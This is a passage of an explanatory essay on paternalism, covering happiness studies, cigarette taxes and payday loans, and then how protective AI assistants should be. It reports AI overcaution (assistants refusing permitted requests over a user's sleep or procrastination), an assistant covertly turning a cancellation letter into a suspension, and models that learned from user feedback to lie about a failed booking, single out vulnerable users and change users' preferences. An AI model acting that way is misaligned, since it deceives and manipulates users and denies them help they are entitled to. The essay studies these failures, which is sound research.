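The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, and the margin of error allows for anything from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. The calculation also assumes that the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did. If getting "stay" slightly discouraged people, whether or not they obeyed, and lowered the group's average happiness by 0.1 points, dividing by 0.112 would turn that into a spurious gain of 0.9 points. When only decisions about quitting a job are counted, the estimated gain is 5.2 points on the ten-point scale, which is hard to believe.

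Many participants also didn't reply. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 people had received their second survey. To find out who hadn't replied, he used reports from friends or relatives whom some participants had named before the toss. On important decisions, 75 percent of those who had followed the toss returned the six-month survey, compared with 68 percent of those who hadn't. This difference exaggerates how many people the toss influenced, but doesn't by itself make change look better than it was.

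A worse problem would arise if happy people were especially likely to reply after tossing "change" and unhappy people after tossing "stay". Levitt found no sign of this for important decisions, though his six-month check covers only 478 people. The participants were mostly young, male, well educated and fond of his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to consider letting a coin decide.

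If the result is right, it shows that some people misjudge large decisions, but not that an adviser would judge those decisions better. A coin toss contains no information about anybody's job or marriage. It helped on average because it pushed some people who were inclined to hesitate towards change. People trying to protect others often discourage change, and a friend who talked these people into keeping their secure jobs would probably have made many of them less happy.

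### Do protective taxes and limits make people happier?

Governments already protect people from some of their own choices, so researchers can look at whether those people become happier. Cigarette taxes are a good test because economists have two opposed theories of smoking. According to one, smokers weigh the pleasure against the harm and decide that smoking is worth it, so a tax only raises the price of something they enjoy. According to the other, many smokers want to smoke less but keep giving in, so a tax can help them. Both theories predict that smokers will cut down when the price rises, so researchers can't tell from sales figures which is correct.

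Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys of happiness instead. They matched American surveys from 1973 to 1998, and Canadian ones from 1985 to 1998, with changes in state and provincial cigarette taxes. They used facts such as age, income and education to estimate how likely each person was to smoke, then checked whether likely smokers became happier or unhappier relative to their neighbours when the tax went up. They did this rather than compare smokers before and after a tax rise because the tax itself makes some people stop smoking.

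In both countries, likely smokers were less often unhappy when taxes were higher. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points. A 50-cent tax would therefore reduce it by almost 8 points, which is about the difference in unhappiness between the poorest and richest quarters of the population. Gruber and Mullainathan calculate that, if the pattern continued, cutting smoking by 60 percent would remove all unhappiness among American smokers.

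They admit that these effects are very large, but think smoking is harmful enough to make them plausible. The result held after they controlled for unemployment, local trends and how governments might have spent the revenue. Still, no cigarette tax could plausibly help people as much as moving them from the bottom of the income distribution to the top, so something else was probably improving the lives of likely smokers at the same time.

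A larger European study found the opposite. *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2013) used a similar method on surveys of 629,930 people in 40 countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Higher prices lowered the life satisfaction of likely smokers, including those who wanted to give up. Smoking bans in places such as bars and workplaces made no difference on average. But smokers who had recently tried to quit and failed, about a third of all smokers, were more satisfied with their lives where there was a ban.

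Odermatt and Stutzer think this may be because certain sights and places set off cravings. Someone who is trying to quit finds it hard to watch a friend light up in a pub. A ban spares her that, whereas a higher price leaves the craving just as strong and makes it more expensive to satisfy. The finding about bans also depends on estimates of who had tried to quit, so it needs confirming. But it suggests that a government can protect people more successfully when it helps them do what they have already tried to do. The government then doesn't have to decide for them how much the pleasure of smoking is worth.

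Payday loans are small loans that people normally repay on their next payday. A typical one costs $15 for every $100 borrowed over two weeks, an annual rate of 391 percent, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics say borrowers don't foresee this and get trapped in debt. By 2019, eighteen American states had effectively banned the loans.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested whether borrowers foresee that they will borrow again. They surveyed 1,205 people taking out loans at 41 shops in Indiana, then checked their later borrowing in a state-wide database. On average, borrowers put their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks at 70 percent. Among those offered no reward for staying out of debt, 74 percent borrowed again in that time.

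The least experienced quarter of borrowers, who had taken out three loans or fewer in the past six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. The rest were right on average, though some may have been too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

Before publishing, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 people who knew about payday lending or behavioural economics to guess the result. The average expert thought that borrowers would be too optimistic by 30 percentage points. The true figure was 4, so the average expert was off by 26 points, much more than the borrowers were.

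The borrowers did have another problem, because they expected to borrow more than they wanted to. To measure this, the researchers offered some of them $100 if they stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and found out what guaranteed sum each borrower considered equally good. Suppose a woman expects the offer to cut her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. Half the time she will borrow anyway and lose the $100, an average loss of $50. In another 20 percent of cases she will go without a loan to get the money, and if that inconvenience is as bad for her as losing $50 on average, it reduces the offer's value by another $10. The offer should be worth about $40 to her, or less if she dislikes risk. If she values it at more than $40, she must see some benefit in having a reason not to borrow.

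On average, borrowers valued the offer 30 percent more than they would have if they had cared only about the money and the loans. In an economic model based on these results, banning the loans made borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing made them better off in some versions of the model but not others. "Better off" means getting more of what they want in the long run, so the model doesn't show whether either policy would make them happier.

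### Why people restrict one another

A protector may also be mistaken about his own motives. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let some participants decide which payments, at which dates, another person could choose from. These participants often removed the options that would appeal to an impatient person, even though they could have given advice instead, and they believed this was for the other person's good.

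*Projective Paternalism* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, compared three explanations. The participants might have been correcting errors, as a well-informed planner would. They might have been removing options they wished they could resist themselves, like a gambler who wants every casino closed because he can't stay away. Or they might have been imposing their own ideals on other people, like someone who wants casinos closed because he admires thrift. The last explanation fitted best.

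Participants removed the impatient options even when every payment lay in the future, although economists usually regard impatience as an error only when somebody gives in to an immediate reward. A person who prefers the earlier of two payments that are both months away may simply want the money sooner. Ambuehl and colleagues also found that participants' behavior in the laboratory predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported. A protector's sincere belief that he is helping is therefore weak evidence that he is, though his ideals may happen to suit the other person.

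People seem more restrained when the problem is a false belief. In *Free to fail?*, Björn Bartling and co-authors asked Americans whether they would intervene when someone was about to choose badly because he was wrong about his options. A large majority would give him the correct information, but only a minority would take the choice away. In the experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), participants restricted someone else's choice much less often when that person was fully informed. Most people's instincts about false beliefs therefore resemble soft paternalism. They may be more willing to use force when they disapprove of what somebody wants, but they are then less likely to be correcting a real mistake.

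### When is a choice a mistake?

Suppose a teacher retrains as a nurse and a year later rates his life lower than before. That doesn't necessarily mean he made a mistake. His school might have closed, and staying would then have made him even unhappier. Or he may have taken a sensible risk and been unlucky in his first hospital. The first year may also be much harder than later years.

Or, like Ana, he may have wanted something other than happiness and known that choosing it would make him less happy. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes a study in which Benjamin and colleagues surveyed students from 23 medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. Their rankings agreed with their own predictions of happiness and life satisfaction only about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Some preferred a more prestigious hospital, for example,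 or one in a place where their spouse wanted to live.

Benjamin argues that so many future doctors are unlikely to have got such an important decision wrong, and that they gave up happiness on purpose. This isn't conclusive, because people do get important decisions wrong. But the students had predicted that they would be less happy at those hospitals, so a failure to foresee this can't explain their choices.

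Regret is better evidence of a mistake than unhappiness is, as long as the person regrets the decision and not only the result. Someone who loses a sensible bet may just wish she had been luckier. Regret and unhappiness were also only weakly connected in the coin-toss study. At two months, the correlation between being happy and thinking one had decided correctly was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match.

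People can also talk themselves out of regret. A woman who has put herself and her partner through a painful separation may not want to admit that it was a bad idea. Levitt checked for this by asking friends whom the participants had named. The friends reported almost the same difference in happiness between people who had made a change and people who hadn't. This counts against self-deception, unless the participants had deceived their friends too.

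A choice is also likely to be a mistake if the person made it with missing or false information and would choose differently if she had the facts. For example, according to Allcott and colleagues, Bertrand and Morse told first-time payday borrowers about the fees and about how likely people are to borrow again, and this reduced their borrowing. Unlike regret, this evidence is available before any harm is done, because a protector can give someone the facts and see whether she changes her mind. If she doesn't, as Ana didn't, the protector has one less reason to think she is making a mistake.

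Information doesn't help people who know the facts and still can't do what they intend. With them, a protector should look for a reversal, where someone chooses one thing when tempted, angry or frightened and wants another when calm. Gruber and Mullainathan report that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they wouldn't be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Intentions made almost no difference among those who smoked more than a pack a day. Five years later, 74 percent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had expected to carry on.

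It is easy to say that one would like to quit, though, and some smokers may say it because they think they should. The payday borrowers gave stronger evidence, because they turned down guaranteed money in favor of an incentive not to borrow. The European smokers who had tried to stop also gave stronger evidence.

The calm judgement isn't always the right one, either. A man might resolve every Sunday to spend his evenings studying accountancy, and go dancing every Friday instead. He may be weak-willed, but he may also be wrong on Sundays about what he wants from life. If he is glad on Saturday morning that he went, his friends have no good reason to side with the Sunday plan.

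A protector has to decide before the person chooses, so the person's later regret can't guide that decision. Ana's friends could instead talk to other people who have left secure jobs for small farms. If most of them wish they had stayed, her friends should introduce her to a few of them. But if those people moved to be happier, their regret wouldn't show that Ana is making a mistake, because she is moving for a different reason.

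## How protective should an AI assistant be?

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to help her write a resignation letter. She says she is leaving her hospital job to run a small farm, and that her friends expect her to be less happy there. That night Leo, a porter at the same hospital, asks the assistant for one too. He hasn't slept for three nights, his manager humiliated him in front of a patient that afternoon, and he writes that he can't see the point of going on. He wants to send the letter before he goes to bed.

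The assistant could respond to either of them in at least seven ways.

| Response | To Ana | To Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Write the letter | Write the letter and ignore the rest of his message |
| Inform | Point out that her leaving date may affect her pension | Tell him how to reach a crisis line, and that he may be able to take sick leave |
| Ask a question | Ask when she wants to leave | Ask whether he is thinking of ending his life |
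| Advise against | Tell her she may regret giving up a secure job | Tell him that tonight is a bad time to decide |
| Add delay | Suggest that she wait a month | Suggest that he wait until he has slept |
| Redirect | Offer tips for enjoying her present job | Ask who could be with him tonight |
| Refuse | Decline to write the letter | Decline to write the letter |

Ana needs the letter, and perhaps the fact about her pension. She has already heard the case against leaving from people who know her far better than the assistant does. Offering her tips for enjoying the hospital would treat a decision she has made as a problem to fix.

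Leo's resignation letter is the least urgent part of his message. The assistant should ask him directly about suicide, tell him where to get help and suggest that he leave the letter until morning. A soft paternalist can accept all of this, because exhaustion and despair can distort someone's judgement for a night or a week. If Leo still wants to resign once he has rested, he has as much right to make that decision as Ana has to make hers.

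Refusing to write the resignation letters would protect neither Ana nor Leo, because each could write one in ten minutes. After a refusal, Leo might also close the conversation, which could be his only contact with anyone that night.

### Changing the letter without saying so

An assistant can also seem to comply while changing what the letter does. It might give Ana a warm, well-written letter that asks for a year's unpaid leave. This would be like Marta hiding the landowner's offer, except that Ana would send the letter herself.

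In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an assistant does this. Each of 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a new company. With help from a scripted assistant, they wrote a letter encouraging others to invest. Then the main investor pulled out $6,000, and the participants decided to withdraw and told the assistant to draft a cancellation.

When the assistant simply drafted the cancellation letter, 53 of 60 participants sent it. In another group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment. In that group, 52 people sent a letter, but only 7 of them sent a cancellation. The other 45 sent the suspension, and 11 of these said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. People in this group were no more likely than those in the first to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

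In the remaining groups, the assistant either objected openly or asked whether the participant wanted its view. Only 47 to 61 percent of these participants sent a letter, but every letter sent was a cancellation. Open disagreement stopped some people from acting, while the altered letter made most people do something other than what they had asked for.

The decision was artificial, and participants weren't very committed to it. Even when the assistant complied, 43 percent said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. They also couldn't edit the letter. Ana would probably notice that her resignation had turned into a request for leave, but she might miss a smaller change, such as a sentence inviting the hospital to persuade her to stay.

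The experiment also shows that asking can discourage people from acting. Merely offering an opinion cut the share who sent a letter from 88 to 61 percent. If Levitt's coin-toss study is right that people are already too cautious about large changes, an assistant that asked everyone whether they were sure would keep some of them in jobs they would be happier leaving.

An assistant may become more obstructive as it learns more about someone. In another of Yang's experiments, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing a past dismissal with an AI model, then abruptly asked for a letter that contradicted the view the two had settled on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could retest, including Claude, wrote the letter every time. When the executive asked for their opinion, nearly every response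 from every model drew on the earlier discussion, so the models differed mainly in whether that discussion kept them from fulfilling the request.

People don't have to give an assistant reasons for their choices. The executive gave none for the change, which may have made it look like a lapse. If Ana had spent the winter asking the assistant how to be more content at the hospital, those questions would be a poor reason to make her defend her letter in spring.

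### What developers promise and what users complain about

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and also to give weight to their long-term flourishing. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy. Anthropic regards both flattery and moralising as failures of care.

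OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI published a rule that an assistant should briefly say so if it thinks a conversation is working against the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance about users who show signs of delusion or mania, and a section on supporting people's relationships with one another.

Under either set of rules, the assistant should give Ana her letter with at most one short remark, and give Leo much more attention. It is harder to tell which of them a given user resembles, and both companies leave much of that judgement to the model.

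A company's rules also don't guarantee how its assistant will behave. In 2025, Sturgeon and colleagues tested assistants with HumanAgencyBench, which measures habits such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging people to learn. They found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding attempts to influence users' values, so an assistant can support someone's autonomy in one way and undermine it in another.

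*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that users objected in 2025 when ChatGPT became too flattering, and again when a later version seemed cold. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no mental health problems.

Yang collected 118 public reports of assistants and chatbot companions that resisted or second-guessed their users, or drew on earlier conversations. In one, an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, and it took this as procrastination. In another, an assistant declined to help with a technical task because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly, which had nothing to do with the task. These reports can't show how common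 this behaviour is, but they show how easily concern for a user can turn into supervision.

### Training assistants to serve long-term well-being

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's choices between two replies, which makes replies like the preferred one more likely. This works well for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, but less well for relationship advice, because the person choosing between the replies can't see how the relationship turns out.

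Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but repeating it for weeks can delay the user in facing the truth. Nobody rating a single reply would notice this effect.

In August they proposed that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They would judge the mode by later outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks them through, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. Ana might want a concierge for her letter and a coach for her business plan.

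How protective an assistant becomes depends heavily on which outcome its developers measure. If they train it to raise users' life satisfaction a year later, it will learn to talk people like Ana out of farming, but if they train it to reduce regret, it may learn to help her, since she may well be glad she went. Anderson and colleagues mention both kinds of measure and say that their proposal doesn't depend on any one theory of well-being. But developers have to choose a measure to train the assistant, and their choice will favor, at least roughly, either hedonism or one of its rivals.

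Another objection is that people who need a challenge may not ask for one. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without being told which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one. Most of this group said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

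The conversations were very short, and someone choosing an adviser for a year might choose differently. An optional mode would still help the large minority who preferred something else. The result is stronger evidence against relying on choice alone to protect people from flattery than against offering such a mode.

### Who decides what counts as flourishing?

In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues make the broader proposal that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychologists once concentrated on mental illness. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and universities.

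Supporters of AI systems that help people live up to their deeper goals recognise that these systems could become paternalistic if developers built in hidden values and presented the resulting pressure as kindness. They argue that users and communities should choose the systems' goals. Someone who asks for help in living up to her own deeper goals has consented to the guidance, but a company that defines those goals for her is imposing them.

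One of the reports that Yang collected shows how a user can consent in advance to being held to a rule, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for some, the assistant declined and reminded him of the rule, which delighted him. If he had insisted, though, the assistant should have given way, because nothing was impairing his judgment and he was entitled to change his mind about how to spend his afternoon.

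The proposal is less clear about what should happen when a user and her community disagree. Ruth's church might want an assistant that encourages faith, while Ruth wants to read critics of her religion. If the church's choice wins, the assistant could take away her ability to question what she was taught, and that ability was the best reason to think her faith was her own. She should be able to change the setting in matters that mainly concern her own life, without the church finding out. But many users never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default will in practice decide for them.

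### Should an assistant have a lawyer's duties?

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their clients' interest rather than their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar standard for the companies that develop AI assistants. Erickson argues that developers should accept an adviser's responsibilities because they design assistants to seem like attentive advisers who understand the user. Their assistants would have to protect the user's private information, disclose conflicts of interest and put the user's good ahead of keeping the conversation going.

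The duty of loyalty is the strongest part of this proposal. If Ana asks how to finance her farm and the company behind the assistant takes money from payday lenders, she should know that. We don't need to settle what well-being is to say this, because on any plausible theory the company would be serving itself at her expense.

The duty to serve Ana's best interest is much harder to apply. An investment adviser has a fairly well-defined job, and the client has usually agreed to it. Ana's assistant helps with her letters, her health and her friendships, and nobody has told it how to weigh her happiness against her freedom to run her own life. A company that took "best interest" to mean happiness could call the assistant disloyal for helping her resign.

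Erickson accepts that a strict version of the duty would threaten autonomy. An assistant could warn someone about the risks of vaping and still answer questions about it, and would refuse only in extreme cases. How protective it was would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm was, and whether it would affect other people. These considerations are sensible, but soft paternalism and balancing views would already include most of them, so the fiduciary standard adds little except loyalty.

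### Do assistants give way to vulnerable people?

*Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) warned in July about the opposite failure. The study's imaginary user says that her day was so hard it felt like dying, then that people treat thirty-year-olds as past their prime. In one version, she then asks which luxury item would make her look impressive. In others, she asks how to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, mentioning appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

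Across 900 sessions, GPT 5.4 helped with the request in 91 percent of cases and Grok 4.1 in 99 percent. Both usually said first that the purchase or the romance wouldn't fix what was wrong. Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for when a model expresses sympathy over how unfairly people treat the user, then helps her pursue what it has just discouraged. Claude 4.6 never helped with the request, so the term describes only the other two models.

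Claude may not have done better. Lee codes a response as making matters worse if it gives the user practical help with her request, even when it also offers a better explanation of her distress. But an adult is entitled to buy a handbag even when she is unhappy. Lee also recognises that restriction reduces a user's autonomy and trust, and recommends a supportive answer that includes one small cue that her distress may have another source and lets her decide what goal to pursue.

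The study has no real users, so it can't show which response would have helped anyone. Lee ran three scripts 100 times on each model with randomness at its lowest setting. As a result, many of the 900 sessions were close to repeats and added little evidence. Using other scripts might also have changed the ranking.

The three requests also need different treatment, because a bag costs money, while cosmetic surgery is hard to reverse and appetite suppressants can be dangerous. On Feinberg's view, choosing the surgery must be more fully voluntary than choosing the bag. And since she has just said she felt like dying, the assistant should find out whether she is safe before giving any of these answers.

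### What happens to people who take the advice?

Advice can look good without improving anyone's life. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from AI models above the most popular answers on Reddit, but they judged the advice itself, not its effects. To measure those effects, researchers have to randomly assign who gets advice and later ask people how they are.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people from the British public. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. More than 60 percent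 said so even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse.

People who discussed a problem with the model felt slightly worse right afterward than people who talked with it about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ. Giving the model personal information about the user produced slightly better results than withholding it, but no better than a chat about hobbies.

Luettgau and colleagues had some participants talk to a version of the model instructed to follow safe therapeutic practice. The instruction made no detectable difference to participants' later well-being or to how often the model wrote something potentially harmful. Only 0.09 percent of messages were potentially harmful, and a separate filter stopped them from reaching anyone. Telling an assistant to be careful may therefore do little for people with everyday problems. We can't tell from this trial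 whether it would help someone like Leo, because each participant had only one conversation and most weren't in crisis.

The trial also had no group that went without conversations, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little or neither did. The questionnaires mostly measured mood, symptoms and satisfaction, so if the assistant had helped Ana leave for her farm, the trial would have counted her as a failure.

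Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Over three weeks, those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it, often about something unwise they were thinking of doing. People with the flattering one felt better after each conversation and were keener to act on its advice. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

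The researchers classed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirming. They found no difference in emotional well-being between the flattering, neutral and challenging assistants. If being challenged is good for people, the benefit either takes longer than three weeks to appear or is something other than feeling better.

An app built to improve well-being may do more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that university students offered Flourish, a well-being app, had more positive feelings than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over the term. Yet *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people who gave up AI assistants for 14 days became less lonely and saw more of other people than those who gave them up for one day. All of them had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so the sample may be missing heavier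 or more attached users. The two results are compatible, because an app designed to improve students' well-being differs greatly from an assistant that will talk about anything for as long as the user likes.

### How an assistant differs from a friend or a government

Ana's friends have known her for twenty years, but an assistant usually knows only what she has typed. Developers are trying to change this. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches people use their computers for at least four days and infers their motives. Twelve people tried it and found that its suggestions met their underlying needs better than a simpler system's did. But inferring motives is risky. In a separate test, raters judged the system's inferences to be much deeper than those of an existing method but, on average, slightly less accurate.

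Users may also trust an assistant more than its knowledge of them justifies. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model every day for five days. How close they felt to it, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Users may therefore come to rely on an assistant as they would on an old friend, even though it hardly knows them, which is a strong reason for restraint.

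A developer also applies one policy to millions of people. Suppose a million people ask an assistant to write a resignation letter in a year, and 20,000 of them are in a state like Leo's. The assistant recognises 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags 18,000 people like Leo and 49,000 people like Ana, so about 27 percent of the people it flags need protecting (18,000 ÷ 67,000).

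In the earlier break-even table, blocking a choice required a probability above 0.38 even on the most favourable assumption. So the assistant shouldn't block the choices of people it flags, even though it recognises nearly everyone in Leo's state. Suggesting that they sleep on it requires a probability of only 0.05 if the suggestion lowers a user's well-being by 0.1 points, 4 points are at stake and half the people like Leo follow it. If someone's life may be in danger, far more is at stake, so the assistant should ask about the danger on much weaker evidence.

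These numbers are invented, but the same problem will arise whenever the people who need protecting are a small minority. It is a reason to prefer mild responses that the user can see and ignore. Developers also have enough users to test whether a protective feature works in trials on thousands of people. Friends can't do this, so a company that imposes an untested feature has less excuse than a worried friend who interferes.

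A company that earns more when people keep talking to its assistant has a reason to make the assistant flatter them, so users need some protection from the assistant itself. This isn't paternalism, because making an assistant less flattering, or stopping it from begging users to stay, removes an influence on their choices without limiting what they can choose. But a company may also call a restriction protective when it mainly wants to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, which is a reason to distrust its judgement about what is good for people. Unlike a government, it doesn't have to defend its rules to voters.

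However, an assistant's refusal is less serious than a legal ban, because users can usually go elsewhere. It is closer to the landowner's refusal to rent to Ana. For the same reason, refusing is a poor way to protect anyone, since Leo can switch to a more compliant assistant that won't ask how he is. Being able to leave only helps people who know what their assistant is doing, so it doesn't help someone whose assistant has quietly altered her letter.

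Leaving an assistant will also become harder as people hand over more of their affairs. If Ana's assistant only drafts letters, she can ignore it and write her own. But if it also runs her email and calendar and deals with the landowner, she could lose the farm because it declined to pass on her acceptance of the lease.

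## What happens when an AI system shapes the preferences it is meant to serve?

Ana's assistant would be acting against what she wants if it lost her the farm by not passing on her acceptance. An assistant could also change what people want and then supply it, and they would have nothing to complain about. Developers often train and judge AI systems by user satisfaction. A system can raise its satisfaction score by giving people more of what they like or by getting them to like what it gives them, and the score doesn't show which has happened.

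### A ten-day example

Suppose Ines asks an assistant every evening for something to read and scores each piece from 0 to 10. She likes long articles about natural history and gives them 6. If the assistant sent her celebrity gossip instead, she would give it 2 at first. But after three evenings she would know who everyone is and want to find out what happens next, and from then on she would give it 9.

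Natural history: 10 × 6 = 60

Gossip: (3 × 2) + (7 × 9) = 69

Gossip gets the higher total. But by Ines's original tastes, each evening of gossip is worth 2, so the ten days are worth only 20.

This can happen without anyone planning it. If developers train the assistant to get the highest total over ten days, training will strengthen whatever behaviour produces that total. The developers may never find out that the behaviour worked by changing what Ines likes.

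Which topic scores higher depends on how many days the developers count. After n days, where n is at least 3, natural history has earned 6n points and gossip has earned 6 + 9(n − 3). The totals are equal on day 7, so gossip scores higher only if the developers count more than a week. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a similar result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If a system can keep someone more satisfied on average after changing them than it ever could without changing them, the best policy over a long enough period is to change them.

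Counting satisfaction over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of misleading headlines, which get more clicks at first but then make people trust the recommendations less. A system that counts only today's clicks will use such headlines, but it may learn to avoid them if it counts clicks over a month.

The totals also can't show that Ines has been badly treated, because the same numbers could describe Omar's introduction to opera. Suppose he would have rated an evening at home 6, rated his first three operas 2 and has rated every opera since 9. Judged by his original tastes, Lena wasted his evenings, but few people would say she harmed him. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that mathematically identical changes can look like manipulation or like help, depending on the story told about them.

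### Whose tastes should count?

To judge what a system does to someone whose tastes change, we have to decide which tastes to use. Carroll and colleagues write θ for the state of mind from which a person judges things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In a simplified version of their notation, R(x, θ) is the score that someone in state θ would give to x. If the system provides x₁ on the first day, x₂ on the second and so on, the total is

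R(x₁, θ) + R(x₂, θ) + … + R(x₁₀, θ)

and the dispute is about which θ belongs in each term. The table applies four possible answers to Ines.

| Standard | Which tastes judge each day | Natural history | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those she had at the start | 60 | 20 |
| Current | Those she has that day | 60 | 69 |
| Final | Those she has at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Idealised | Those she would have if she were wiser or better informed | Depends on the ideal | Depends on the ideal |

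The current standard is the one that rewards the assistant for changing Ines, though it seems fair because the person living through each day judges it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. Over three days or more, a system using the current standard does best by converting him. Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to this standard when they count clicks as they happen.

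The final standard is attractive because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. However, it gives a system even more reason to change people, because it ignores their earlier objections. By day ten Ines loves gossip, so when she looks back, even the three evenings she disliked score 9. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. A reply can then score well by winning the reader over with flattery or false confidence.

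The initial standard protects Ines from the gossip, but it also holds people to the preferences they started with. Suppose a man begins using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those habits even if he was about to question them. Retraining it on his newer preferences might not help, because by then it could have talked him out of changing. Existing assistants can make a milder version of this mistake. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant, without permission, lets its accumulated picture of a user override what the user now asks for.

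Requiring a system to serve people's initial preferences doesn't always stop it from changing those people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would turn him into a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

Under an idealised standard, the system would serve the preferences that Ines would have if she knew more or thought more clearly. Nobody knows what those preferences are, so in practice a developer would have to decide. A developer who was convinced that wiser people read philosophy could push Ines towards it, claiming that she would want this if she thought more clearly.

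Carroll and colleagues examine eight standards altogether. One uses the tastes a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. This allows for ordinary change, but it doesn't count in a system's favor that it helped people develop better than they would have by themselves, which is often the purpose of a tutor or therapist. Another permits a policy only if, in every state of mind they could end up in, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Judging by her original tastes, Ines would reject the gossip if she would otherwise have read natural history, but Omar, judging by his, would reject the opera too. In many cases the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

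Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful. One reason may be that the standards' totals depend on what people receive, not on how they feel about being changed. Omar might have been glad for a friend to broaden his tastes, while Ines might have told the assistant on the first evening that she didn't want to get hooked on anything. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such wishes directly. The assistant would learn more from these wishes than from any of the totals, which can't distinguish Omar's case from Ines's.

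### From simulated users to real ones

In 2024, the evidence that user feedback could teach a language model to manipulate people came mainly from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta, on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that didn't work. The users disliked hearing about the error but couldn't see it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

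In another setting, the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug abuse. When only 2 percent of them rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave it only to them. It behaved well with everyone else, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change.

Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of travelling instead. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but it is a reason not to accept a system's stated concern for people as evidence that it is good for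 them.

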